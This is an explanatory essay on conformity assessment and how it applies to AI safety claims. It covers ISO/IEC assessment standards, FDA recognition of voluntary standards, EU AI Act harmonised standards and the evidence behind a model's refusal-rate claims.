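# Conformity assessment against voluntary AI safety standards and the checking of test data

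## What is a claim of conformity, and what evidence can stand behind it?

Conformity assessment means showing that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. A laboratory does this when it tests a toy, an auditor when she reviews a company's records, and a manufacturer when it signs a declaration that its product meets a standard. A standard is a document that sets out rules or characteristics for repeated use and that a recognised body has approved by consensus. Most standards are voluntary. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, relies on them heavily. The FDA's *Division of Standards and Conformity Assessment* describes a voluntary consensus standard as one that a standards body develops or adopts under rules of transparency, openness, balanced representation and due process. Nobody has to follow such a standard unless a regulation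 incorporates it, but a regulator can formally accept it as one way to meet a legal requirement.

Standards bodies are extending this apparatus to artificial intelligence. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report from the European standards organisations, reviews how the existing methods would apply to AI systems. Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, also publish claims, such as that a model stayed below some danger threshold or that the company followed its safety policy. These look a lot like claims of conformity. How much trust they deserve depends on distinctions that people worked out for pipes, toys and medical devices, and those distinctions are easier to learn from such products than from AI.

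### Who makes the claim, and who vouches for them

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish the standards that give conformity assessment its common vocabulary. These standards are numbered in the 17000s, and the first, ISO/IEC 17000, defines the terms used in the rest. Its current edition, *Conformity assessment* (2020), defines conformity assessment as the demonstration that an object fulfils specified requirements, and a specified requirement as a need or expectation that someone has stated. So nobody can assess whether a product is safe until somebody has written down what safe means for that product.

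*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the usual steps. Someone gathers evidence about the object by testing, inspecting or auditing it. Someone then decides whether the evidence shows that the object meets the requirements and, if it does, issues an attestation, which is a formal statement to that effect. Test results alone are not an attestation, because a person must first judge them. For mass-produced goods, the assessor often repeats some of the checks later to see whether the attestation still holds, a stage called surveillance.

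Who that person works for decides what sort of assessment it is:

- First-party assessment is the supplier checking its own product.
- Second-party assessment comes from someone with a user's interest in the product. The obvious case is a buyer, but ISO/IEC also puts consumer groups and regulators here when they act for users.
- Third-party assessment comes from someone who is independent of the supplier and has no user interest either.

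An assessment still counts as first-party if an outside firm carries it out on the supplier's behalf and under the supplier's control. The standard gives the example of a consultant who carries out a company's internal audits. So an AI developer that hires an outside team to test its model and directs how the team does it has not obtained a third-party assessment under this definition.

A first-party attestation is called a declaration of conformity. ISO/IEC 17050 covers it in two parts, one for the declaration and one for the documentation a supplier needs to support it, such as test reports. FDA's *How to Use Consensus Standards in Premarket Submissions*, a training talk for device makers, lists what the agency wants to see in a declaration: who is responsible, which device it is, the statement of conformity with the standards it covers, the date and place, a signature, any limits on the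 statement's validity, and any supplemental documentation. Carnahan and Phelps write that declarations generally suit cases where a nonconforming product would do little harm, where penalties are adequate, or where somebody can remove bad products from the market. The last condition matters for AI because a developer that has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) cannot recall the copies, as a manufacturer could recall a kettle.

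A third-party attestation is a certification. ISO/IEC 17065 sets the requirements for bodies that certify products, processes and services, chiefly that they be competent, consistent and impartial. CEN-CENELEC identify it as the preferred standard for third-party assessment of high-risk systems under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The standard is about to change, and DIN's *Conformity assessment* (2026), a German draft edition, presents a final-draft revision for public comment until 28 October 2026. A certificate carries more weight than a declaration because the certifier is supposed to be free of commercial pressure to approve. ISO/IEC notes that neither is in itself a legal guarantee.

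Someone must also check the certifier. Accreditation is a third party's formal confirmation that a laboratory or certifier is competent for specific tasks. A testing laboratory seeks accreditation against ISO/IEC 17025, which covers whether it can produce valid results. Accreditation bodies have their own standard, ISO/IEC 17011. CEN-CENELEC arrange the chain in five levels, from the accreditation body at level one to the product, service or organisation under assessment at level five.

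No higher body assesses the accreditors at the top of the chain, so they declare their own conformity, as Carnahan and Phelps point out. Accreditation bodies support those declarations by evaluating one another. Since 1 January 2026 a single organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation (2026), has run this system worldwide. It replaced two older bodies, one for laboratories and inspectors and one for certifiers, and kept peer evaluation as the basis of confidence. The system works tolerably well for trade in goods, but accreditation covers only particular tasks, so a laboratory's excellent record on electrical appliances is no evidence that it can test a language model.

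### What the claim refers to

A claim of conformity means little until the reader knows what kind of document the claim is made against. Three kinds of standard matter when judging such a claim.

Some standards prescribe how to manage an organisation, such as ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. An auditor checks the company's policies and procedures against the standard and looks at whether staff follow them. A certificate of this kind gives customers evidence that the company works in an orderly way. It doesn't contain a measurement of any product, and a well-run company can still make a bad one. Software still provides a decent argument for such standards. CEN-CENELEC recount that under the EU's older medical device rules, assessors expected makers of software devices to run a full quality assurance system because nobody can test software exhaustively. If testing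 can only sample what a program does, how its makers work is also useful evidence.

Other standards prescribe how to run a test, including what equipment to use, how to prepare the sample, how many times to measure, and what to record. They make results comparable between laboratories but don't set a minimum acceptable result. A supplier can therefore follow such a standard, get a poor result, and still truthfully report that it tested in conformity with the standard.

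The remaining kind also sets an acceptance criterion, the value a result must reach to count as a pass. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a water pipe standard that specifies the pressure a pipe must withstand and a test method for checking this. Here, even a bare "it conforms" carries information about performance. If the supplier is honest and competent, anyone can look up the pressure and the method in the standard and work out what must have happened in the laboratory.

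The FDA bases its working rule for how much documentation a device maker should send with a declaration of conformity on this reasoning. The FDA talk sorts the cases as follows.

| What the standard contains | What the FDA wants with the declaration |
|---|---|
| A test method and an acceptance criterion, and the maker applied both as written | Nothing more |
| A test method only | The criterion the maker tested against |
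| An acceptance criterion only | The method the maker chose, and why |
| Neither | The complete test report |
| Design requirements | Nothing more |

The maker has to fill in whatever the standard leaves open. Where the standard offers a choice of test methods, the agency asks which one the maker chose and why. The same logic applies to the row on design requirements. For example, a design standard for pipes might require copper of a certain gauge. Conformity would then establish what the pipe is made of, but not how well it holds water.

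Even with the best kind of standard, a declaration of conformity leaves out information about the product. It omits the margin by which the product passed, so a pipe that barely survived the test and one that could have taken twice the pressure get the same declaration. It also covers only the requirements in the standard. Carnahan and Phelps describe a coffee pot that meets a safety standard that covers its cord and not its heating element. The declaration would be true, but a buyer would be wrong to take it to mean that the pot was safe.

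### Two meanings of "test data"

People in product safety and people in machine learning usually mean different things by "test data". Carnahan and Phelps use it to mean what a laboratory produces when it tests a sample. A clearer name for this is test records, which include the settings, inputs, outputs, scores and logs from a test, along with notes of any deviation from the plan. In machine learning, the phrase normally refers to the questions or cases on which someone tests a system, and a clearer name for these is the test set.

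The AI Act deals with both in its provisions on notified bodies, the organisations that EU countries designate to carry out third-party assessment. CEN-CENELEC quote the text as EU governments approved it in February 2024. A notified body gets full access to the "training, validation, and testing datasets" where its task requires it. These datasets are collections of cases and include the test set. The next provision lets the body demand further evidence or further tests from the provider, and requires it to run adequate tests itself if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. A developer could comply fully with the first provision by handing over every question in the test set, without showing any of its system's answers.

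### Five degrees of evidence

Suppose someone doubts a claim of conformity. What the supplier can show them falls roughly into five degrees:

1. A signed declaration. The supplier states that the product conforms and names the standard.
2. A summary of results. The supplier adds the main figures, and perhaps the criterion and the method.
3. A full test report. It describes what the laboratory tested, under which conditions, with all the results and any deviations.
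4. The raw test records. These are the readings and logs from which someone wrote the report.
5. A repeat test by someone else.

The scale is informal, but its lower end matches the FDA's practice, which already separates a bare declaration, supplemental documentation and a complete report. The scale measures how much evidence a doubter can see, regardless of who did the work. A buyer who reads a third-party certificate still sees only a signed statement, but trusts it because the certifier saw more. The FDA relies on similar trust in a voluntary programme built on accredited test laboratories. It expects to ask fewer questions about how the testing went when it has reason to trust the laboratory behind a declaration.

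In an invented example, a standard caps the temperature of an electric kettle's handle at 60 °C and prescribes the test: fill five kettles to the line, boil them, and measure each handle at three points. From the manufacturer's declaration, a shop learns that no handle went above 60 °C, provided the manufacturer is telling the truth. The summary adds that the hottest reading was 52 °C, which leaves some margin. The full report names the laboratory and the model number, gives all fifteen readings, and mentions that the technician reran one kettle because a probe had come loose. A reader can check that explanation in the raw records, which contain the temperature log from the abandoned run. A probe reading room temperature would fit the explanation, but a handle reading of 63 °C would contradict it.

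The records can't reveal whether the manufacturer sent the laboratory five specially made kettles, but buying a kettle in a shop and boiling it can. Such repeat tests cost very little, and regulators use them. For instance, the certifiers that approve radio transmitters for the US Federal Communications Commission must obtain samples from the supplier or the marketplace, test them and report every year, according to Carnahan and Phelps. The possibility of such a check does much to keep manufacturers honest in the declarations they sign, even for the many products that nobody ever tests again.

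A developer might claim that its model gives no dangerous help in biology. The first problem is that this isn't yet a specified requirement. It could mean that the model refuses hazardous requests, or that a novice with the model gets no further towards a weapon than a novice with a search engine, and a model might pass on one reading and fail on the other. The claim also concerns the future. ISO/IEC distinguishes verification, which confirms the truth of results already obtained, from validation, which confirms that a claim is plausible for an intended use. An assessor can use test records to verify that a model refused certain requests last month. Concluding how it will treat next month's users takes a further argument, which is weaker for a model than for a kettle because users make requests that no tester thought to try.

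Suppose the developer chooses to test refusals and writes its own criterion: the model must refuse at least 95% of a set of 400 hazardous requests. (These figures are invented too.) A signed declaration now means something, but only to a reader who has the criterion and knows what the 400 requests are like. The summary gives a refusal rate of 97%. The kettle's hottest reading captured most of what anyone needed to know, but this average omits the important part, what the model wrote in the twelve cases where it didn't refuse. Eleven of those responses might be textbook material and the twelfth a real step towards a pathogen.

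The full report would identify the exact version of the model, record whether its safeguards were switched on, and explain the test method. If the testers asked each question once, in plain words, the 97% figure applies only to users who do the same, and a determined user will rephrase and try again. The report should also disclose who decided what counted as a refusal, since a biologist and an automated grader may disagree.

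Only the raw records would let an outsider check that judgement. A biologist who read the 388 supposed refusals might find several in which the model apologised and then answered the question anyway. But every log includes the question, so publishing the records would also publish the test set. A developer could then spoil the test by training a later model to refuse exactly those 400 requests. Publishing the twelve failures may also be dangerous in itself. Developers therefore have good reasons to keep raw records private, but a developer with something to hide would give the same reasons, so outsiders can't tell which developers are hiding something.

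The kettle and the model differ most in how easily an outsider can repeat the test. Anyone can buy a kettle without the manufacturer's permission. Unless the developer has published the model's weights, an outsider can reach the model only through the developer's own service. By then the service may run a newer version with different safeguards, and the developer may suspend an account that sends 400 hazardous requests in an afternoon. A proper repeat therefore needs the developer's cooperation. It also needs new questions, because a model that had learned to refuse the original 400 requests would pass them again. Rerunning those requests would still show whether the first results were recorded honestly.

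## How does a regulator come to accept a voluntary standard?

A voluntary standard gains legal force only when a public authority decides to rely on it. The authority can accept the standard as one way to meet a legal requirement and leave companies free to use another, which is mainly how American medical device law and EU product law work. A stronger option is to write the standard into a regulation, so that everyone the regulation covers must follow it.

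### Recognition in the United States

American agencies rely on private standards partly because the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the Executive Office of the President, requires them to in a directive called Circular A-119. The circular's earliest versions date from the late 1970s, and Congress put the policy into statute in 1996 with the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act. Under the current text, which OMB (2016) issued after several years of consultation, federal agencies must use voluntary consensus standards in both regulation and purchasing instead of "government-unique" standards, which the government writes for its own use. OMB still listed the circular in May 2026.

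The 1996 act favors private standards, but its exceptions are wide enough that no regulator has to accept a bad one. An agency can refuse a voluntary standard if using it would be inconsistent with law or "impractical". OMB defines impractical to include any standard that would fail to serve the agency's needs, or that would be more burdensome or less useful than another. An agency that uses a government-unique standard instead must report its reasons to OMB.

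OMB also says that an agency should weigh several factors before it adopts a standard, including the level of protection the standard provides, whether small firms could comply with it, whether the agency could enforce it, and how far the standards body kept any single interest from dominating. In OMB's view, measurement and testing standards that are mainly empirical ordinarily need less scrutiny than standards that rest on less objective factors. For example, whether a method correctly measures the current that leaks from a heart monitor is an empirical question, while theDECISION about how much leakage a patient should have to tolerate is partly a judgement about acceptable risk.

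For medical devices, Congress went further and gave the FDA a specific procedure for recognising standards, which it added in 1997 as section 514(c) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (*Performance standards* in the U.S. Code). Anyone may ask the FDA to recognise a standard from a nationally or internationally recognised standards organisation. The agency has 60 calendar days to decide whether to recognise all, part or none of it, and must publish its reasons.

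If the FDA decides to recognize the standard, it enters it in an online database with a recognition number and a supplemental information sheet. A device maker needs the number, which shows that the maker may cite the standard in a declaration of conformity, and the sheet, which gives details such as the types of device concerned and any dates on which recognition will lapse. The formal notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, can come later, because the agency usually publishes these notices in batches at least twice a year. The FDA's guidance, *Appropriate Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards in Premarket Submissions for Medical Devices* (2018), allows makers to declare conformity as soon as the number appears.

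The FDA recognises a specific edition of a standard, and sometimes only certain clauses of it. When the standards body revises the text, the FDA has to decide whether to recognise the new edition. If it does, it normally sets a transition period in which makers can still use the old one, so that a company halfway through testing doesn't have to start again. After that, the FDA withdraws the old edition by a notice in the Federal Register. It can withdraw any recognised standard in the same way if it finds the standard no longer appropriate. Devices that reached the market under the old edition stay legal, but new devices can't rely on that edition, even if they closely resemble the older ones.

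Under the U.S. Code, the FDA must accept the maker's declaration of conformity unless it finds that the supporting data don't demonstrate conformity or that the standard doesn't apply to the device. The maker may instead ignore the standard and submit other evidence. But declaring conformity makes the standard binding, because a device that departs from it is then legally "adulterated". Falsifying a declaration is also a prohibited act.

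### Citation in the European Union

Under the New Approach, which dates from 1985, EU product laws contain only "essential requirements" and European standards supply the technical detail, as the European Ombudsman recounts. Standards therefore have a larger role than in the United States. A company that reads only the law may learn that its AI system must be robust, but not how to test for robustness.

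Regulation 1025/2012, available in consolidated form on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, governs how a standard gets from a request to legal effect:

1. The European Commission asks one or more of the three European standards organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) to draft a standard. It specifies what the content must achieve and sets a deadline.
2. The organisation has one month to say whether it accepts. Only representatives of the national standards bodies may take this decision, and the same goes for adopting the finished text. Companies that belong to a standards organisation in their own right can't settle either matter.
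3. A technical committee writes the draft. An annex, known as Annex Z, maps the requirements in the standard to the provisions of the law that they support, and consultants whom the Commission appoints check the mapping. The national bodies then comment on the text and vote.
4. The Commission and the standards organisation assess whether the result complies with the request.
5. If the standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

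In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) stress that the legal effect comes from the last step, the citation, and not from the standard itself. Two identical texts would have quite different value to a company facing an inspector if only one had been cited.

Citation of a standard creates a presumption of conformity. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a provider that follows a cited standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. According to the European Commission, this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and it has followed a cited standard on record keeping. An inspector who considers its logs inadequate has to show that they fall short of the law. Without the standard, the company would have had to explain and defend its own logging scheme.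 The company must comply with the law in both cases, and the inspector can still prove that it has not.

The Commission doesn't draft the standards, although its officials attend meetings of the committee working on AI. They can spot problems early, but the Commission's main power is to refuse to cite the finished standard in the Official Journal. A member state or the European Parliament can also lodge a formal objection, with a detailed explanation, if it thinks a harmonised standard doesn't entirely satisfy the requirements it aims to cover. The Commission must then consult and decide whether to publish the reference, refuse it or publish it with a restriction. If the reference is already in the Official Journal, the Commission can keep, restrict or withdraw it. It publishes these decisions on its *Notification system* page.

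The Commission decides on new citations under the advisory procedure, in which a committee of member states gives a non-binding opinion. It decides whether to withdraw or keep an existing citation under the examination procedure, in which a large enough majority of member states can block the decision. National governments therefore have more control over a standard's removal than over its entry. Consumer groups and companies can't lodge a formal objection themselves and have to persuade a government or the Parliament to do so.

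### If no standard arrives

Under Article 41 of the AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 41* page, the Commission may write "common specifications" itself if the standards organisations refused its request, missed the deadline, produced something that doesn't comply with the request, or paid too little attention to fundamental rights. It may do so only if no reference to a suitable harmonised standard has appeared in the Official Journal and none is likely to within a reasonable period.

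Common specifications carry the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard. They are stricter than a standard for providers that prefer their own methods, who must justify that their solution meets the legal requirements to at least an equivalent level. The specifications are meant to be temporary, since the Commission must repeal them, or the overlapping parts, once it cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements. A member state that finds a specification inadequate can complain to the Commission, which must assess the complaint and may amend the text.

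Article 41 extends to general-purpose AI models, the category that includes frontier AI. But the Commission can write common specifications only after it has requested a standard on the obligations concerned. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, points out that the request of May 2023 left out the obligations for general-purpose models. That request alone therefore didn't allow the Commission to write common specifications for those models, however slowly the standards bodies worked.

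### When a standard becomes compulsory

A regulator can instead incorporate a standard by reference. The regulation then names the standard and requires compliance with it, usually without reprinting the text. It gives the standard's title, its edition and an address where the document can be bought or inspected. The FDA cites as an example its rules on unique device identifiers, the codes that allow hospitals to trace a product.

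A maker can use other evidence instead of meeting a recognised standard, but not instead of meeting an incorporated one, because that standard has become part of the rule. An incorporated standard is also harder to update, since adopting a new edition generally requires amending the regulation, whereas a new edition of a recognised standard needs an FDA decision and a notice. OMB tells agencies to review regulations that incorporate standards periodically, because companies could otherwise remain legally bound to an edition that the standards body replaced long ago.

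The FDA can also write its own mandatory standard, but given the steps required, it might prefer to recognise someone else's. Under the U.S. Code, the agency must propose the rule publicly, justify the need for it, and allow at least 60 days for comment. It may have to send the proposal to an advisory committee if someone shows good cause. The finished standard normally can't take effect until a year after publication. Recognising an existing standard takes 60 days from the request and doesn't require any company to change what it is doing.

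### What acceptance does not settle

Conformity with a recognised standard generally satisfies only part of a premarket submission, the file that a maker sends to the FDA before selling a device. Companies sometimes treat conformity as approval of the product, and the FDA repeatedly warns against this. A device may raise a safety question that no recognised standard addresses, or a regulation may require information beyond the standard. Some devices need animal tests or clinical studies. The agency reviews the whole submission and may find the evidence insufficient even when every declaration of conformity is truthful.

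The FDA reports that some makers also cite an edition it doesn't recognise, overlook that it recognised only part of a standard, or cite a standard that doesn't apply to their type of device. A declaration with any of these mistakes looks fine to an outsider, so a buyer who sees a standard's number on a data sheet would need to check the edition, the recognised clauses and the device type before drawing any conclusion from it.

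The presumption of conformity in European law has the same limit, since it extends only to the requirements that the standard covers. The Joint Research Centre notes that a document containing only guidance and recommendations can't support the presumption, because it contains nothing that a product could fail to meet. A widely used international standard may also differ in purpose from the law. ISO/IEC 42001, for instance, helps an organisation set up a system for managing AI, but the European Commission found that the standard's goals and definitions don't match the quality management system that the AI Act requires, and asked for a new standard. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may well be useful to a customer, but it doesn't establish that the holder has complied with the AI Act.

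### Private bodies and public law

Many people object to this arrangement. They argue that industry experts dominate the committees, that the standards they write have the effect of law, and that the standards bodies charge the public to read them.

There is good evidence for each part of the complaint. NTIA's *Role of Standards* (2024), from the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, names the dominance of industry as one of three weaknesses in standards-making for AI. The agency found at least one draft standard on AI assessment that outsiders couldn't view without joining the process through a national member body. It also calculated that the ISO/IEC and IEEE standards cited in comments it received would cost more than $1,700 in total, including $174 each for the standards on testing laboratories and product certifiers. That expense is negligible for a large company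 but might matter to a small charity trying to comment on several drafts.

Nobody has to use a cited or recognised standard, but I think that freedom is limited in practice because the alternative is so much more work. Bisconti and Galisai describe a provider without a standard as having to defend its own approach "line by line". A big manufacturer with a regulatory department can do that, but a small one will probably buy the standard and follow it. For the small firm, a voluntary standard is then only slightly different from a compulsory one.

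The EU's highest court has twice had to decide how much of the objection to accept. The first case, James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt, arose from cracks in a Dublin youth centre. The builder had laid crushed rock under the floors, and pyrite in the rock had swelled. The builder sued the supplier, and the dispute turned partly on a harmonised standard for such material. Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it could interpret a document that a private body had written. In October 2016 the Court held that it could, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference. The Court reasoned that the Commission requests the standard, supervises the process and gives the result its legal effect. It also held that the presumption attached to the standard didn't bind the Irish courts when they decided whether the rock was good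 enough under the contract of sale, so a supplier can benefit from the presumption with regulators and still lose a contract claim brought by its customer.

In March 2024, the Court of Justice held that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety, because citizens need access to the rules that determine their rights and duties. Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that publishes legal texts, and an Irish group called Right to Know had asked the Commission for copies. The Commission had refused, to protect the standards bodies' copyright, and a lower EU court had agreed, but the Court of Justice overturned that judgment. It didn't decide whether harmonised standards can have copyright, and its ruling concerned documents the Commission held. The ruling therefore gives no general right to free copies of ISO standards, or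 of the standards the FDA recognises.

In the United States, a standard that an agency incorporates into a regulation must be "reasonably available" to the people affected. OMB asks agencies to consider the price of copies, whether the standards body will offer free read-only access while the public comments on the rule, and whether it can supply a summary that a layperson can understand. No single factor is decisive, so an agency can make a standard compulsory even if people have to pay to read it.

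The two European rulings confirm the objection's main point, that these documents are law in a meaningful sense. They let courts interpret the text and citizens ask to see it, which are two of the protections that normally come with law. They don't change who sits on the committees. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, wants to deal with that problem earlier, while the laws are being written. In *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), BEUC asks EU lawmakers to make their laws specific enough that standards bodies have little room for interpretation, and to have every relevant proposal checked for delegated lawmaking before it goes forward.

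Industry groups complain about the opposite problem. DIGITALEUROPE's *Assessing merits and bottlenecks in Europe's standardisation system* (2024) blames the checks that the Commission introduced after the James Elliott ruling for serious delays in citing standards. BusinessEurope (2025) adds that the growing role of the courts has made companies less willing to take part, and that the 2024 ruling has put relations with the international standards bodies at risk. It cites a study that put the EU's share of contributions to the European standards system at 0.53%, with other public and private contributors supplying the rest. Both organisations represent businesses that want faster citation, and neither their complaints nor this figure proves that the rulings caused the delays. But the financial worry is serious, because if sales of standards fall, either governments will have to pay more for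 drafting or the committees will depend even more on companies that can afford to send staff.

Defenders of the system usually appeal to expertise and speed, and expertise is the better argument. OMB wants agencies to benefit from private-sector knowledge, and it would be odd for a government to employ its own specialists in every kind of pump, cable and catheter when the people who build them are willing to write down how to test them. Bisconti and Galisai similarly argue that a legal duty to manage AI risk remains a general principle until someone breaks it down into tasks and checks that an auditor can follow. Without a shared method, each provider would devise its own way to prove compliance, and assessors would struggle to compare them.

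The argument from speed is weaker. A regulator can recognise a standard quickly because another body has already done the slow work of writing it. An ISO/IEC standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication, according to figures cited by NTIA. The European work on AI has followed a similar timetable. The European Commission requested standards in May 2023 and expected the first harmonised ones to appear in 2026, after which it would still have to review them. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers have moved them to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review (July 2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The Joint Research Centre attributed part of the drafting delay to the difficulty of reaching consensus on what the new standards should cover, although the consensus procedure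 is also supposed to make them legitimate.

Expertise also can't justify every decision a committee makes. Engineers know better than legislators how to measure whether a hiring system performs worse for women than for men, but they have no special authority to decide how large a difference is acceptable. The Center for Democracy and Technology makes this point about standards for auditing bias in a comment that NTIA quotes. Standards bodies often avoid such questions by describing how to measure a risk without setting a threshold. This keeps them within their expertise and helps a standard survive changes in technology, but a product can conform to a standard with no acceptance criterion and still perform badly. NTIA therefore warns governments and the public not to assume that a company following such a standard has reduced its risks to an acceptable level, and concludes that a separate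 law or regulation has to set the limit.

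## Which standards for testing AI exist, and which count in law?

By late 2026 the European Commission had cited only one standard under the AI Act in the Official Journal, a step that creates the presumption of conformity. That standard covers how a company manages its work, not how well an AI system performs. Several other documents explain how to test AI, but they lack this legal status and leave others to set the pass mark. The table lists the main ones, with "prEN" marking a draft European standard.

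| Document | What it assesses | Does it prescribe a test? | Does it set an acceptance criterion for results? | Standing under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286:2026 | A provider's quality management | No | No | Cited in October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | A provider's risk management | It requires a test plan and test reports | No, the provider sets its own | Draft |
| Other drafts in the EU set | Data, logs, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, conformity assessment | The Commission asked for test methods where applicable | Still open | In development |
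| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's AI management system | No | No | Not cited |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | The certifiers that audit against ISO/IEC 42001 | No | No | Not cited |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | AI systems and their components | Yes, a test process and a range of techniques | No | Not cited |
| ETSI TS 104 008 | Whether a changing AI system still conforms | Yes, a repeating cycle of measurement | No, the provider derives thresholds | Not cited |
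| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Language models, by automated benchmark | Yes, as recommended practice | No | None, as it is voluntary US guidance |

### The one cited standard

EN 18286 sets requirements for a provider's quality management system, the policies, procedures and responsibilities it uses to keep its products compliant. CEN-CENELEC's announcement, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), presents it as the first standard supporting the AI Act. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, the standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026. The standard took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

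In its October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC explained that "quality" here can mean compliance with every AI Act requirement that applies to providers. The draft had clauses on design, data, suppliers, system changes, monitoring after sale, the reporting of serious incidents, and verification and validation. Under the last of these, an auditor can ask whether the provider tests its systems and keeps the results. But a management standard doesn't set the error rate above which a system fails.

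EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the AI Act, which covers quality management, according to the law firm bulletin Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). The presumption does not extend to Articles 9 to 15, which set the requirements for the AI system itself, including accuracy and robustness. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants and follows EN 18286 still has to show with its own arguments that the software ranks people accurately.

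### The drafts still to come

The European Commission's current request for standards is the *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), reference C(2025) 3871. It covers ten areas, all for high-risk AI systems. Annex Z of each finished standard must state which relevant requirements the standard does not cover, so a provider should be able to see where its presumption of conformity ends.

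The Commission asked for testing procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable, but it left the committees much discretion over whether to set pass marks for accuracy. The standards must ensure an "appropriate" level of accuracy and require providers to select, declare and reliably measure their own metrics and levels. They must supply metrics for particular kinds of system only "where justified". A committee could therefore set figures for, say, face recognition, or it could leave the figure to the provider, in which case a system that reached a modest declared accuracy would conform.

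The draft standard on risk management lets the provider decide how much risk is acceptable. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the text of prEN 18228 as it went out for comment in May 2026, requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The provider identifies hazards from both intended use and foreseeable misuse, estimates how probable and how severe each harm is, and compares the estimates with its criteria. It then adds safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, for each hazard and overall. A separate clause covers testing, including a plan, monitoring and a report.

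Two companies whose software picks out patients for urgent treatment could both conform to the draft, even if one accepts missing one urgent case in a thousand and the other accepts one in a hundred. The second company would have to justify its choice, because the provider must take the generally acknowledged state of the art into account and the draft has an annex on objective evidence for such criteria. An auditor could use that requirement and the annex to challenge an extreme choice, but would have to argue about what is reasonable, which is much harder than comparing a result with a number in a standard.

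This approach isn't necessarily lax. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, also lets the manufacturer decide what risk is acceptable. But other medical device standards cover particular hazards, and some set limits, such as how much current may leak into a patient. The drafts on accuracy and robustness could set similar limits for AI if the committees agree on figures.

### Late standards, fixed dates

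CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026. The second deadline was hardly realistic, because the Commission's revised request of 23 June 2025 gave the two bodies only ten weeks, until 31 August, to deliver standards in all ten areas, and they had already reported significant delays.

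In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC responded with measures to speed up the work. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes these measures as exceptional and temporary. Normally, the committee revises a draft after the public enquiry, and the national bodies then hold a formal vote. Under the new measures, a small group of experts already active in the committee finishes the six most delayed drafts, and the working groups then see them for final comments. The public enquiry still takes place. If its outcome is positive, CEN and CENELEC can publish without the formal vote and leave any comments from the enquiry for the next version.

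That treatment of comments is the main drawback of the fast track. If a consumer group pointed out during the enquiry that a test for bias overlooks people with disabilities, the committee might agree, but the first edition would still appear with the flaw. If the Commission then cited that edition without restriction, providers who used the flawed test would benefit from the presumption of conformity until a corrected version replaced it. CEN-CENELEC answer that the enquiry remains open to all stakeholders and that work on the next version will begin immediately after publication. Small providers may also prefer an imperfect standard to none.

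EN 18286 apparently went through a formal approval vote, which a standards catalogue records as closing on 11 June 2026. CEN-CENELEC had opened the enquiry on it at the end of October 2025, and it was cited just under a year later. If prEN 18228 moves at the same speed, the Commission could cite it around spring 2027. The request for that standard will have expired by then, on 28 February 2027, unless the Commission extends it. CEN-CENELEC aimed to finish the set of standards in the last quarter of 2026, but in October 2026 all except EN 18286 were still in development.

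*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems. According to Mondaq's legal update *EU AI Act News*, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that serves as a safety component in products such as toys or medical devices. High-risk systems in service before those dates generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly.

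The Commission first proposed to start the duties some months after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, and no later than these two dates. The final law keeps only the dates. If a standard on accuracy is still missing in December 2027, a provider must comply anyway and defend its own method, or use common specifications if the Commission has written any. This is hard on small firms, but companies on the drafting committees can't postpone their own obligations by drafting slowly, and everyone else can plan around a date.

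In October 2026 the Commission proposed cutting the average time to develop a European standard from about six years to four, according to Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani* (2026). Companies could use certain interim results to demonstrate conformity before a standard was finished. The proposal would also strengthen duties to involve small firms, civil society and academics. Parliament and the member states have yet to examine it. Interim results would carry the same risk as the fast track, since companies could rely on a text before its critics had finished responding to it. The faster pace has also raised questions about openness, and the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records a request of 27 November 2026 for the Commission to make the drafting of AI standards more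 transparent.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

A company need not wait for the European set to seek certification against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers, such as the competence of their auditors. A certificate from an accredited certifier shows that auditors examined how the company governs its AI work, within a stated scope, and found that it met the standard. The company will have assigned responsibilities, assessed risks by a documented procedure and reviewed its own performance. These practices make it less likely to lose its test records or release a model without approval.

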